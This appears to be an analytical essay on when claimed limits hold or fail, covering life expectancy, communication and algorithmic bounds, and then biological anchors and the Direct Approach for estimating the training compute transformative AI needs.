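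Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, instead compared average lifespans by year of birth. In the leading countries, each birth-year cohort from 1900 to 1938 lived about 0.46 years longer on average than the one before. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Under six forecasting methods, the gain per cohort for people born between 1939 and 2000 falls by 37 to 52%, to between 0.22 and 0.29 years, and none of these cohorts reaches an average of 100.

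Forecasting methods can be biased towards pessimism, as the solar models were, so Andrade and colleagues tested theirs on cohorts born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans are already known. Some methods gave forecasts that were too low. For the best-performing countries, the errors were 13% to 79% as large as the slowdown, so bias could account for little or much of it, depending on the method. The strongest evidence doesn't depend on forecasts. In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five, which Andrade and colleagues could observe for every cohort. Fewer deaths among small children added 0.24 years of life expectancy per cohort in the earlier period but only 0.07 in the later one, because few such deaths remained to prevent.

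A death rate cannot fall below zero. When this hard bound became binding, it removed one source of gains and slowed the rise in life expectancy, but it did not produce a ceiling. The demographers who proposed ceilings tried to predict where the rise would stop, which depends on medicine nobody has invented yet. They would have done better to ask which sources of gains were running out.

Whether the slowdown applies everywhere is still in dispute. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied 450 regions of Western Europe and found that men's average gains in life expectancy fell from 101 days a year in the 1990s to 65 in the 2010s, but rose from 64 to 96 in the region with the highest male life expectancy. Women's gains fell from 72 days a year to 40 on average, but only from 56 to 48 in the leading region. Bonnet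 and colleagues take this as a sign that longevity can still increase. However, the leading regions include the small Spanish province of Soria and the wealthy Swiss canton of Zug, which whole countries may find hard to imitate.

### Limits that held

Engineers came very close to one famous limit and have never passed it. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that a communication channel can carry at most

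capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

bits per second if errors are to be made as rare as the user likes. A telephone line that passes 3,000 hertz, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Shannon also proved that codes approaching this rate exist, although he did not show how to build practical ones.

Engineers took more than 40 years to get close to Shannon's limit. Many of them treated a lower rate, called the cutoff rate, as the practical ceiling, because one important family of decoders needed an unmanageable amount of computation above it. In 1993 Claude Berrou and colleagues presented turbo codes, which used a new kind of decoder that the cutoff rate did not apply to. These codes worked within about 0.7 decibels of Shannon's limit, meaning that they needed roughly 17% more signal power than the minimum. By 2001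 other codes had come within 0.04 decibels in simulations, or about 1% more power than the minimum. Shannon's limit, the hard bound, held and proved tight, but the cutoff rate, the soft bound, failed as a practical ceiling.

Shannon's limit passes all five tests when the channel is fixed. But home internet users care about data rates, and telephone companies could change the channel. Modems in the mid-1990s reached 28,800 bits per second over ordinary voice lines. Companies then began to use frequencies of up to about a million hertz on the same copper wires, and rates rose into the millions of bits per second. A forecast of home internet speeds based on the capacity of a voice line would have been too low by a factor of 100 or more, even though Shannon's mathematics was correct.

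Markov's example of a reasonably tight limit concerns parallel computing. David Fisher showed in 1988 that spreading a computation over more processors helps less than it seems to, because signals take time to travel. In t steps a signal covers a distance proportional to t, so on a flat surface the result can depend on at most about t² processors. Each of them has had time for at most t steps of work, or at most about t³ in total. A computation that takes a trillion steps on one processor therefore needs at least about 10,000 steps on a flat array, up to a constant factor, however many processors the array has. Stacking processors in three dimensions lowers that minimum to about 1,000 steps, but only with an unlimited number of layers. Markov finds that communication limits many parallel computations in practice, apart from easily divided work such as web search.

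### Limits conjectured for algorithms

Computer scientists often believe, without proof, that a problem cannot be solved quickly. Two such beliefs lasted for decades before they were disproved in October 2026.

Many researchers assumed that no algorithm could lower the exponents in the running times of two well-known problems. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network with n points, and the classical methods take about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

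The two hypotheses were false, but their estimates of running time were almost exactly right. For a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting any extra overhead. The new method would halve the work only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The exponents may fall further, as the exponent for multiplying matrices did after its first small improvement. For now, programmers who planned around the old limits have no reason to change anything, but proofs that used the hypotheses to show that other problems are hard now rest on a false premise.

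Researchers had used reductions, which turn one problem into another, to link 3SUM and shortest paths to many other problems. A much faster algorithm for any of those problems would also give one for 3SUM or shortest paths, so decades of failure on all of them had seemed to be many separate pieces of strong evidence for the hypotheses. But the links also meant that a single discovery could refute all the hypotheses at once, as happened when the new algorithm solved a version of one central problem, finding triangles in sparse networks. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach before with a better-known set of algebraic identities, but it hadn't worked. An older identity by Arnold Schönhage had the right structure.

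There were also proofs that certain restricted kinds of algorithm, such as those that find shortest paths only by comparing the lengths of routes, could not beat the old exponents. These proofs still hold, but they do not cover the new method, which removes the lengths and counts triangles by multiplying matrices. Engineers exceeded the Shockley–Queisser limit in the same way, by building devices outside the class it applies to.

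Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, by the school method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.81, and by 2026 others had brought it below 2.372. It cannot be less than 2, because an algorithm has to write down the n² entries of the answer. Researchers had long conjectured that the true exponent was 2, so that multiplying matrices would take hardly more steps than writing them down. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it is 9/4.

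In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof did not produce an explicit algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon supplied one. On November 24 OpenAI proved that the exponent is also at least 2.25, so the old lower bound of 2 was correct but too low. For tables with a million rows and columns, raising the exponent from 2 to 2.25 multiplies the number of steps by about 30, ignoring constant factors. *Three-Block Bounds for the Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors* (2026) has already used the result to prove the minimum amount of arithmetic needed for a related operation on four three-dimensional tables.

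After fifty years of steady improvement, it was natural to expect the exponent to fall to 2. This was the same mistake as extrapolating clock speeds to 10 gigahertz, except that here the limit was a mathematical fact that nobody had yet found. One well-supported conjecture failed in October and another in November, in opposite directions, which is a good reason not to assume that a field's consensus about its limits is biased in either direction.

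### What the record supports

The cases loosely fit a pattern. Bounds that came from a law or a proof held when people applied them to exactly what the law or proof covered, such as one exposure, one junction, one channel or one class of algorithm. They failed when people applied them to something broader that users wanted, such as smaller chips or faster internet connections, because there were other ways to achieve it. A forecaster who meets a claimed limit should therefore ask how many other routes exist and how much someone would pay to find one.

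Bounds that rested on judgement mostly turned out to be false. Dublin's ceiling and the solar floors were both set close to the performance of the time, in steadily improving fields, by people who could not see where the next improvement would come from. In that position, the trend has usually been a better guide than the claimed limit, though clock speeds and matrix multiplication show that it is not a safe one.

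These cases are a biased sample, so they can't show how often claimed limits fail. A broken limit makes news, while a limit that holds produces no event to remember. Suppose that forecasters claim 100 limits and 70 of them hold. If people later remember 80% of the broken limits but only 10% of the others, they will recall 24 broken limits and 7 that held. They will conclude that about 77% of claimed limits fail, when the true figure is 30%.

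The bias can also enter research. Oeppen and Vaupel's best-known statistic is that ceilings on life expectancy were broken, on average, five years after publication. That average covers the ceilings from 1928 to 1990, all of which had been broken. Oeppen and Vaupel acknowledge that some more recent ceilings still stood, but these had no breaking date to include. The record is strong evidence that demographers had been too pessimistic for decades, but it gives a much weaker estimate of how long the next ceiling will last.

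People also put more effort into breaking some limits than others. The chip industry earned enormous sums from each new generation of chips, so it could afford water-filled lenses, extra printing steps and finally a new source of light. A limit that blocks nothing profitable can stand for a long time without anyone learning whether it was real, because nobody has the same motive to beat it. This matters for claimed limits on AI training, where the money at stake is very large.

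A fairer test would choose its cases before anyone knew how they turned out. Way and colleagues come closest to this for costs. Their method rests on earlier tests with about 50 technologies, in which researchers made roughly 6,000 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at the time. The actual errors closely matched those the method had predicted. Even this sample probably leans towards technologies that lasted long enough for someone to record their costs.

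Way and colleagues also report that costs after inflation have stayed roughly flat for the great majority of technologies, a pattern that anecdotes leave out. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. A 1975 forecast that these would never get much cheaper would have been right so far. Solar power, batteries and transistors belong to a small group whose costs fall for decades, and most of the famous broken limits come from that group.

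Because of this selection problem, forecasters who judge by famous cases alone will set their confidence c in a soft bound too low for bounds in general. But a low c is reasonable for a technology that is already known to be improving fast, has a lot of money behind it, and faces a ceiling based on judgement, because the famous cases are a better match for it.

The table gives the outcome of each case and the test that decided it.

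| Claimed limit or forecast | Who stated it, and when | What happened | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light of 193 nm cannot print lines closer than 69 nm | Follows from Abbe's formula of 1873 | Held for a single exposure; chip makers reached 52 nm in several steps | Failed: a substitute existed |
| Leakage will dominate chip power below 65 nm | Kim and colleagues, 2003 | New insulators and fin-shaped transistors contained it, but voltages stopped falling | Failed: a substitute existed |
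| Processors will reach 10 GHz | Industry estimates, about 2000 | 3 to 4 GHz | Forecast ignored heat, a limit that passed all five for clock speed |
| A quantum computer will have 50 qubits by 2012 | Quantum computing roadmap, 2004 | IBM announced one in 2017 | Forecast assumed solutions that did not yet exist |
| Wiring will limit chip speed | Bohr, 1995 | Wires became the main source of delay after 2000 | Passed all five |
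| A single-junction solar cell converts at most about 30 to 34% of sunlight | Shockley and Queisser, 1961 | Held; stacked cells reached 39.5% | Failed for solar cells in general: a substitute existed |
| Solar costs will not fall below a fixed floor | Energy modellers, 1997 to 2020 | Costs repeatedly went below the floors | Failed: not true |
| Life expectancy cannot exceed 64.75 years | Dublin, 1928 | Women in New Zealand had passed it by 1921 | Failed: not true |
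| No more than 35 further years at age 50 | Olshansky and colleagues, 1990 | Japanese women passed it in 1996 | Failed: not true |
| Radical life extension is implausible this century | Olshansky and colleagues, 2024 | Average gains have slowed; leading regions of Western Europe have slowed less | Not yet settled |
| A channel cannot carry more than its capacity | Shannon, 1948 | Codes came within about 1% of the minimum power | Passed all five for a fixed channel |
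| A parallel computation on a flat surface needs at least about the cube root of its sequential steps | Fisher, 1988 | Communication limits many parallel programs | Passed all five for programs that need much communication |
| 3SUM needs about n² steps | Hypothesis dating from 1995 | Exponent lowered to 1.9992 in 2026 | Failed: not true, by a tiny margin |
| Shortest paths need about n³ steps | Hypothesis dating from the 2000s | Exponent lowered to 2.9995 in 2026 | Failed: not true, by a tiny margin |
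| The matrix multiplication exponent is 2 | Long-standing conjecture | Proved in 2026 to be 9/4 | Forecast missed a limit that nobody had yet proved |

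## Do the human brain and evolution bound the computation AI needs?

Human intelligence is the only working example of what AI developers are trying to build, so forecasters have often tried to work out how much computation it takes. They can estimate how much a brain performs in a second or over a lifetime, or how much all nervous systems performed while intelligence evolved. These estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, and people disagree about whether any of them bounds the computation AI needs.

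### How much computation a brain performs

Neuroscientists have no agreed figure for how much computation the brain does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to a method that adds up the computation needed to reproduce the brain's parts. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each carries about 0.1 to 2 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He finds this range plausible and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough.

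Another method uses physics to set an upper limit. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a computer needs at most one FLOP to replace each bit erasure, about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. Landauer's principle is a hard bound, but the step from bits to FLOP is a judgement, and Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight. He gives a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

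Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing speed spans a factor of 10,000, and the level he is fairly confident would be enough to match the brain is another 10,000 times higher than the top of that range. If the training requirement is proportional to the brain's speed, a 10,000-fold increase delays the forecast date by 3.9 years when effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and by 7.2 years when it grows 3.6-fold. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates.

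His figures are for the computation that would be enough to run a system as capable as a brain. Training such a system takes far more. ResNet-152, a program that classifies images, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture, but its developers used about 10¹⁹ to train it, a billion times as much. The figures also don't give the minimum needed to run such a system, since a machine might do the same work with less computation.

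### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra's 2020 report estimates training requirements from the brain's speed. She assumes that a transformative model would run at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her central figure for the brain, because she thinks the artificial designs of 2020 are less efficient than natural ones. She then considers six hypotheses about training, each with its own anchor and probability distribution.

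| Anchor | What the training resembles | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What a brain computes by about age 32, multiplied by 1,000 | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁸ after removing amounts that companies could already afford |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network somewhat larger than a brain learns from examples lasting 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Genome | A model as fast as that network, but with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |
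| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples last 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples last 9 hours to 32 years | 10³⁸ FLOP |
| Evolution | Everything that animal nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude even after the adjustment to the lifetime anchor. Cotra relies mostly on the three neural network anchors, which share one formula:

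training FLOP = F × H × N

Here F is the model's speed, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience in one training example, and N is the number of examples. From earlier models, Cotra estimates that a network with P parameters needs about 1,700 × P⁰·⁸ examples. A model of this speed, built like the networks of 2020, would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and need about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. If each example contains a year of experience, or 3 × 10⁷ seconds, F × H × N is about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, close to the median for the long horizon.

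In this formula, a faster brain raises the requirement through both F and the number of parameters, so four orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the brain's speed become about seven in the requirement.

H is Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thinks transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Animals evolved that ability over generations that lasted months or years, so training a model to learn well may require letting it learn for that long before judging it. But researchers may find shortcuts. Human judges can reward steps whose benefits come later, as adults praise a child for doing homework, and skills learned over minutes may carry over to days. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played well with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a match lasts about 20, because its quick tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

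Modest disagreements about how to divide training between short and long tasks greatly change the answer. Suppose a developer uses some share of the training examples for the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder for the next shortest, and so on up to tasks of 32 years. By Cotra's calculation, a share of 80% gives an average horizon of about 15 minutes, while a share of 20% gives about 4.4 years, 150,000 times as long.

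The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. Natural selection searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, and researchers might manage something similar. Cotra doubts that they could do so quickly, because the model would need over a million times more computation per parameter than ordinary networks use, and researchers would already build such models if they knew how. She also checks the idea against mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. If the size of the genome set the cost, a developer in 2020 could have spent about $2.25 million to train a model that picks up new video games as quickly as a person. Several groups had tried to build such systems and failed. Her neural network formula gives about $200 million for the same task, so their failure is unsurprising under that hypothesis.

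### Is a lifetime of computation enough?

The lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range for that speed gives lifetime figures from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was not AGI, although OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, about twenty times the central lifetime figure.

GPT-4 and Grok 4 are both counterexamples to the claim that 10²⁴ FLOP is enough whatever the training method. GPT-4 doesn't rule out success with that much computation by another method, because OpenAI tried only one. GPT-4 was also trained with less than the 10²⁶ FLOP at the top of the lifetime range, whereas Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶.

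The lifetime figure might instead serve as a lower bound. A baby inherits the results of evolution, including a feel for faces, solid objects and the structure of language. A machine starts without them, so it might need more computation. GPT-4 is consistent with this bound but gives it little support. Even if the bound holds, it no longer helps forecast dates, because any leading developer can already afford far more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

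Cotra multiplied the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP by 1,000 because she did not expect it to be enough with 2020 algorithms. One reason was the huge amount of text used to train GPT-3. Another was that a model ten times the size of a brain also needs nearly ten times as many examples, so training it takes almost a hundred times as much computation. She also drew on a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano of technologies with their natural counterparts. Human-made devices used roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much energy, but cost about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make, and Cotra thinks that training a model is more like making a device than running one. She says she chose 1,000 somewhat arbitrarily.

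GPT-4 was consistent with this adjusted anchor. If algorithms improved threefold per year, its 2022 training was equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms, one-fiftieth of Cotra's final median of 10²⁸. Grok 4 is a harder test. Its training was equivalent to between 1.6 × 10²⁸ and 3.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms, depending on how fast algorithms improved, and even the low end is above the median. If Grok 4 is a fair test, it rules out at least half of the probability in the lifetime distribution, which is at least one bit of evidence.

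One disappointing run would not rule out the whole hypothesis. Cotra gave the distribution a long tail of higher values, and her definition of the requirement allows researchers two to five years to find a method that works at a given scale, so a single run is only part of that effort.

### Is evolution an upper bound?

Cotra's estimate for evolution multiplies three rough numbers. Animals have had nervous systems for about 600 million years, or 10¹⁶ seconds in round figures. She assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment, and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Then

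10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Nematodes account for most of the total because there are so many of them. The 7 billion people alive in 2020 together performed about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as the 10²⁵ FLOP/s she assigns to all animals at a typical moment, but people did not exist for almost all of those 600 million years.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is 10,000 times too high. The larger number does match a separate estimate by Ege Erdil, who started from the Earth's energy supply. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out his steps. The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, mostly from the Sun. At the Landauer limit for 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, that would pay for about 10⁴⁷ bit erasures. Erdil then lowers the figure for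 four reasons:

- A FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures (2 to 3 OOMs).
- Real systems work far from the limit (4 to 5 OOMs).
- Most of the energy plays no part in evolution (2 to 3 OOMs).
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin (2 OOMs).

This leaves about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical efficiency with the rates at which real bodies turn energy into computation. They get 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's rate and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the whole body's. The conversion rate explains only part of the reduction. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, and at that rate the Earth's entire energy supply over a billion years would give about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Getting a figure near 10⁴⁰ also requires assuming that only about a ten-millionth of the energy went into anything like computation, and that share is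 the hard part to estimate.

Ahuja and Schmidt published this work as an unpolished draft after about two months of part-time research. Their lower figure is only five times smaller than Cotra's, which moves a forecast date by less than a year if computation grows 10.7-fold a year. The draft is mainly useful as a rough check on her calculation.

Critics have a more serious complaint about the computation needed to simulate the world in which animals evolved. The blogger Meandering Moose argues that a true upper bound must include simulating that world atom by atom. The blogger allows one FLOP per second for each of the 10²⁸ atoms in each of 10¹⁰ people, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and assumes the simulation lasts 10¹⁶ seconds. The post gives a total of 10⁷⁰ FLOP, but Ahuja and Schmidt point out that these factors multiply to 10⁶⁰.

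Either number would make evolution useless for bounding the dates of AI progress. Even at the Landauer limit, 10⁶⁰ bit erasures at room temperature would use the Sun's entire output for more than 200,000 years. But the calculation includes ten billion people for the whole history of nervous systems, and it counts the atoms in their bodies, most of which had no bearing on how intelligence evolved.

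The writer Nuño Sempere suggested simulated worlds that would take much less computation. Using his examples, Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that running the hardware for Minecraft, a video game with a simple simulated landscape, for the whole period would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Hardware that simulates the Earth's atmosphere would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both are negligible beside 10⁴¹ FLOP, but each estimate covers only one world. Minecraft's 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s is 50 million times the computation of a nematode's nervous system, so giving each of 10²¹ animals a separate copy would take about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Cotra expects an environment to take much less computation than the model that learns in it, which is reasonable for a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s but not for a worm's nervous system.

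Cotra's broader answer is that engineers wouldn't copy evolution so literally. The number of animals depended on how many a habitat could support, and was probably far larger than the evolution of intelligence required. Survival is also a noisy test of how good a brain is, and engineers could design less noisy ones. She adds that AlphaStar's training used less computation than nervous systems performed in one second of evolutionary history. Grok 4's training used less than they performed in a minute, yet both systems can do far more than the first animals with neurons. This is good evidence that 10⁴¹ FLOP is much too high as a central estimate, and therefore some evidence that it is safe as an upper bound.

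Once engineers depart from what evolution did, though, the bound depends on a guess about how much they can leave out. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to identify the simplest world in which intelligence would evolve, but gave up, partly because any answer would no longer be based on what actually happened. Extra computation also won't find a design outside the range being searched, and Jennifer Lin, another critic whose work they summarise, says that evolution searched a wider range than the networks of 2020 offer, including brains whose structure changes during life.

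Shulman and Bostrom object that intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck, which could raise the bound further. To estimate by how much, Erdil used the economist Robin Hanson's model of advanced civilisations, in which one arises for about every 10²⁰ planets. Multiplying the bound by 10²⁰ would be far too much, because one long search achieves more than many short separate ones. Erdil puts the correction at no more than about six orders of magnitude, which would raise the bound to at most about 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

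Erdil also gives a reason to make no correction. Hanson's model assumes life must pass several very unlikely steps, spaced roughly evenly through its history, so the latest should have come about 300 million years ago. The abilities that distinguish general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, which suggests they were not among the unlikely steps. Shulman and Bostrom themselves pointed to animals such as crows and octopuses, which evolved impressive problem-solving separately from our ancestors. They concluded this evidence weakens the objection moderately or completely, depending on disputed questions about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. A cautious forecaster could use 10⁴⁷ FLOP, which makes the latest date almost six years later at 10.7-fold growth.

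### Does the comparison with biology hold at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that in brains and machines "the resource gets consumed differently", so the computation one uses is no guide to what the other needs. He adds that the first successful design might not even have the properties that Cotra estimates, such as a number of parameters. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates the point with a Victorian scientist who predicts when spaceships will be invented by extrapolating the size of ships until they are as big as the moon. Larger ships would never have reached space, because the journey required rockets.

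Yudkowsky denies that the calculation gives even a soft upper bound, because that would assume a known method works at the stated scale. He guessed that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

Yet Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did. He thought developers would find methods much better than deep learning, and that the brain's software is far from the best possible. So he objected mainly to her argument. If deep learning fails at every scale and some better method needs a thousandth of the computation, the true requirement is below Cotra's estimate, but her calculation gave no good reason to think so.

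In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky points out that Cotra did not assume that deep learning would produce transformative AI. She argued that once developers can afford one very expensive route to it, somebody will probably have built it by that route or a cheaper one. Karnofsky doubts that an unmodified GPT would be enough, but he considers something close to it a strong contender, particularly with decades of further invention. He also accepts that the bound gives no reason to lengthen a short forecast that rests on other evidence. Elsewhere he writes that he expects many narrower systems to spread through the economy and gradually become more general, rather than one giant training run to produce transformative AI.

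The dispute is about c, the confidence that the argument for the bound is sound. In a passage Ahuja and Schmidt quote, Cotra says the argument depends on the assumption that researchers could probably make 2020 methods produce a transformative model within a few years, given enough data and an amount of computation between a human lifetime's and evolution's. She wrote that her model would not be useful to anyone who thought this unlikely. Yudkowsky thinks it is unlikely, so the bound removes little probability from his forecast.

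Carl Shulman replied to Yudkowsky that, historically, better hardware has driven most improvements in AI software, because researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computation soon after they can afford it. On this view, growth in computation brings about new paradigms, and a lack of them does not hold progress back. If Shulman is right, a forecaster can use the amount of computation to predict progress without knowing which method will succeed.

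Later results count against Yudkowsky's guess about GPT models. Developers have trained language models with more than a thousand times the computation of GPT-3, and these models can do far more than GPT-4 could. The test is imperfect because developers also added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and let models reason at length before answering. Also, no developer is known to have trained a network with close to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the size Cotra had in mind.

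Alexander returned to the dispute in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which finds that progress has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. But he thinks Yudkowsky reasoned well about dates. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning succeeded early or because something better replaced it, and Alexander thinks the first is happening.

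Yudkowsky's defenders count the reasoning models that appeared in 2024 as a change of the kind he predicted. These models use much more computation on each answer, which accounts for some of their gains. Abilities gained this way lower the amount of training computation needed, but Cotra's formula covers only training and leaves this effect out. Alexander considers the effect too small to matter against a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude.

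Alexander also defends Cotra's choice of anchors, arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes Cotra's result. This stability is only weak evidence that the result is right. Averaging reduces error when the estimates are independent measurements of one quantity, like readings from several thermometers in a room. Cotra's anchors are instead rival accounts of how training works, and they all assume that biology is a useful guide to machines. Averaging them does not correct an error in that assumption. Alexander acknowledges that the middle anchor may look good by luck.

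He also claims that progress has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But this confuses two quantities. The evaluation group METR, whose results Alexander uses, measures how long a task takes a skilled person, while Cotra's effective horizon is the length of the examples a model must learn from. If a model learned mainly from short examples and could then do hours of work, that would support her short-horizon hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the median requirement is 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms, and Grok 4's training amounted to less than half of that even if algorithms improved sixfold every year.

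## Can AI's own performance trends bound the computation it needs?

Forecasters can reason from what AI systems already do instead of from biology. Epoch AI's Direct Approach extrapolates how quickly language models get better at predicting text. Daniel Kokotajlo asked what developers could build with a trillion times more computation. Many forecasters now extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The Direct Approach and Kokotajlo's argument give soft upper bounds on the computation needed. Task length gives only an anchor, because the milestone could arrive well before or well after AI reaches whatever length a forecaster picks.

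### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the Direct Approach in 2023. A language model learns by predicting the next token of human text, and its loss is its average surprise per token. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because human text is partly unpredictable. The excess loss, *e*, is the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that minimum. If *e* were zero, nobody could tell the model's writing from a person's.

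Now imagine a judge who has to decide whether a person or the model wrote a text. Measured in natural logarithms, each token of a human text gives a perfect judge *e* units of evidence on average. Going from even odds to 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, takes ln 9, about 2.2 units. People notice less than a perfect judge would, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a slowdown factor *s*:

tokens the judge needs ≈ 2.2 × *s* ÷ *e*

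A scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs, connects *e* to computation. The best-known one comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla. With its constants, and the best split between parameters and training tokens,

training FLOP ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ ÷ *e*⁶·⁵

The forecaster then chooses a task. Suppose that transformative AI must be able to write a scientific paper of 10,000 tokens, and that people need ten times as much text as a perfect judge to recognize the model's writing. The excess loss must then fall to 0.0022, which takes about 10³⁷ FLOP. Under the same formulas, a judge would catch a model with GPT-3's compute after about 80 tokens.

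Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound because AI can be transformative without imitating people this well. A model that writes excellent papers in a recognisably odd style, or better papers than people write, would fail the judge's test but still be transformative. Developers can also use methods that need less computation than pure imitation, such as reinforcement learning.

The bound depends heavily on its inputs. A tenfold change in the task length or in *s* moves the requirement by 6.5 OOMs. In 2024 Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues reanalysed the Chinchilla data and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Their corrected constants lower the requirement for the 10,000-token paper from 10³⁷ to about 10³⁴ FLOP. For the forecaster whose estimate is spread evenly from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹, this doubles the information in the bound, from about 0.5 bits to 1 bit.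 The floor also differs by 0.13 between the two fits, almost sixty times the excess loss used in the calculation. Nobody can check from today's models whether the formula still holds so close to the floor.

Text may run out as well. The 10³⁷ figure assumes about 6 × 10¹⁹ training tokens, while Epoch AI has estimated the stock of public human text at around 3 × 10¹⁴. If a model reads that stock once, its excess loss under the original formula stays above 0.036 however large the model is, and a judge can tell its text from human text after about 600 tokens. The corrected formula raises this to about 2,000 tokens, still much shorter than a paper. Unless developers find other data that work equally well, no amount of computation will make the imitation route succeed.

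The slowdown factor also weakens the guarantee. Suppose people always get some step of the paper right. If the paper gives a perfect judge only 2.2 units of evidence, the model must get that step right at least one time in nine, since a higher failure rate would give the judge more evidence than that. If the judge is ten times slower, the paper can contain 22 units, and the model is guaranteed to get the step right only about one time in 3.5 billion. The forecaster then has to trust that human judges would notice any flaw that matters, which is doubtful for a subtle error in a proof. Without the slowdown factor the guarantee is sound, but the requirement rises to about 4 × 10⁴³ FLOP. That is more than Cotra's estimate for evolution, so it rules out nothing for someone who already accepts her estimate.

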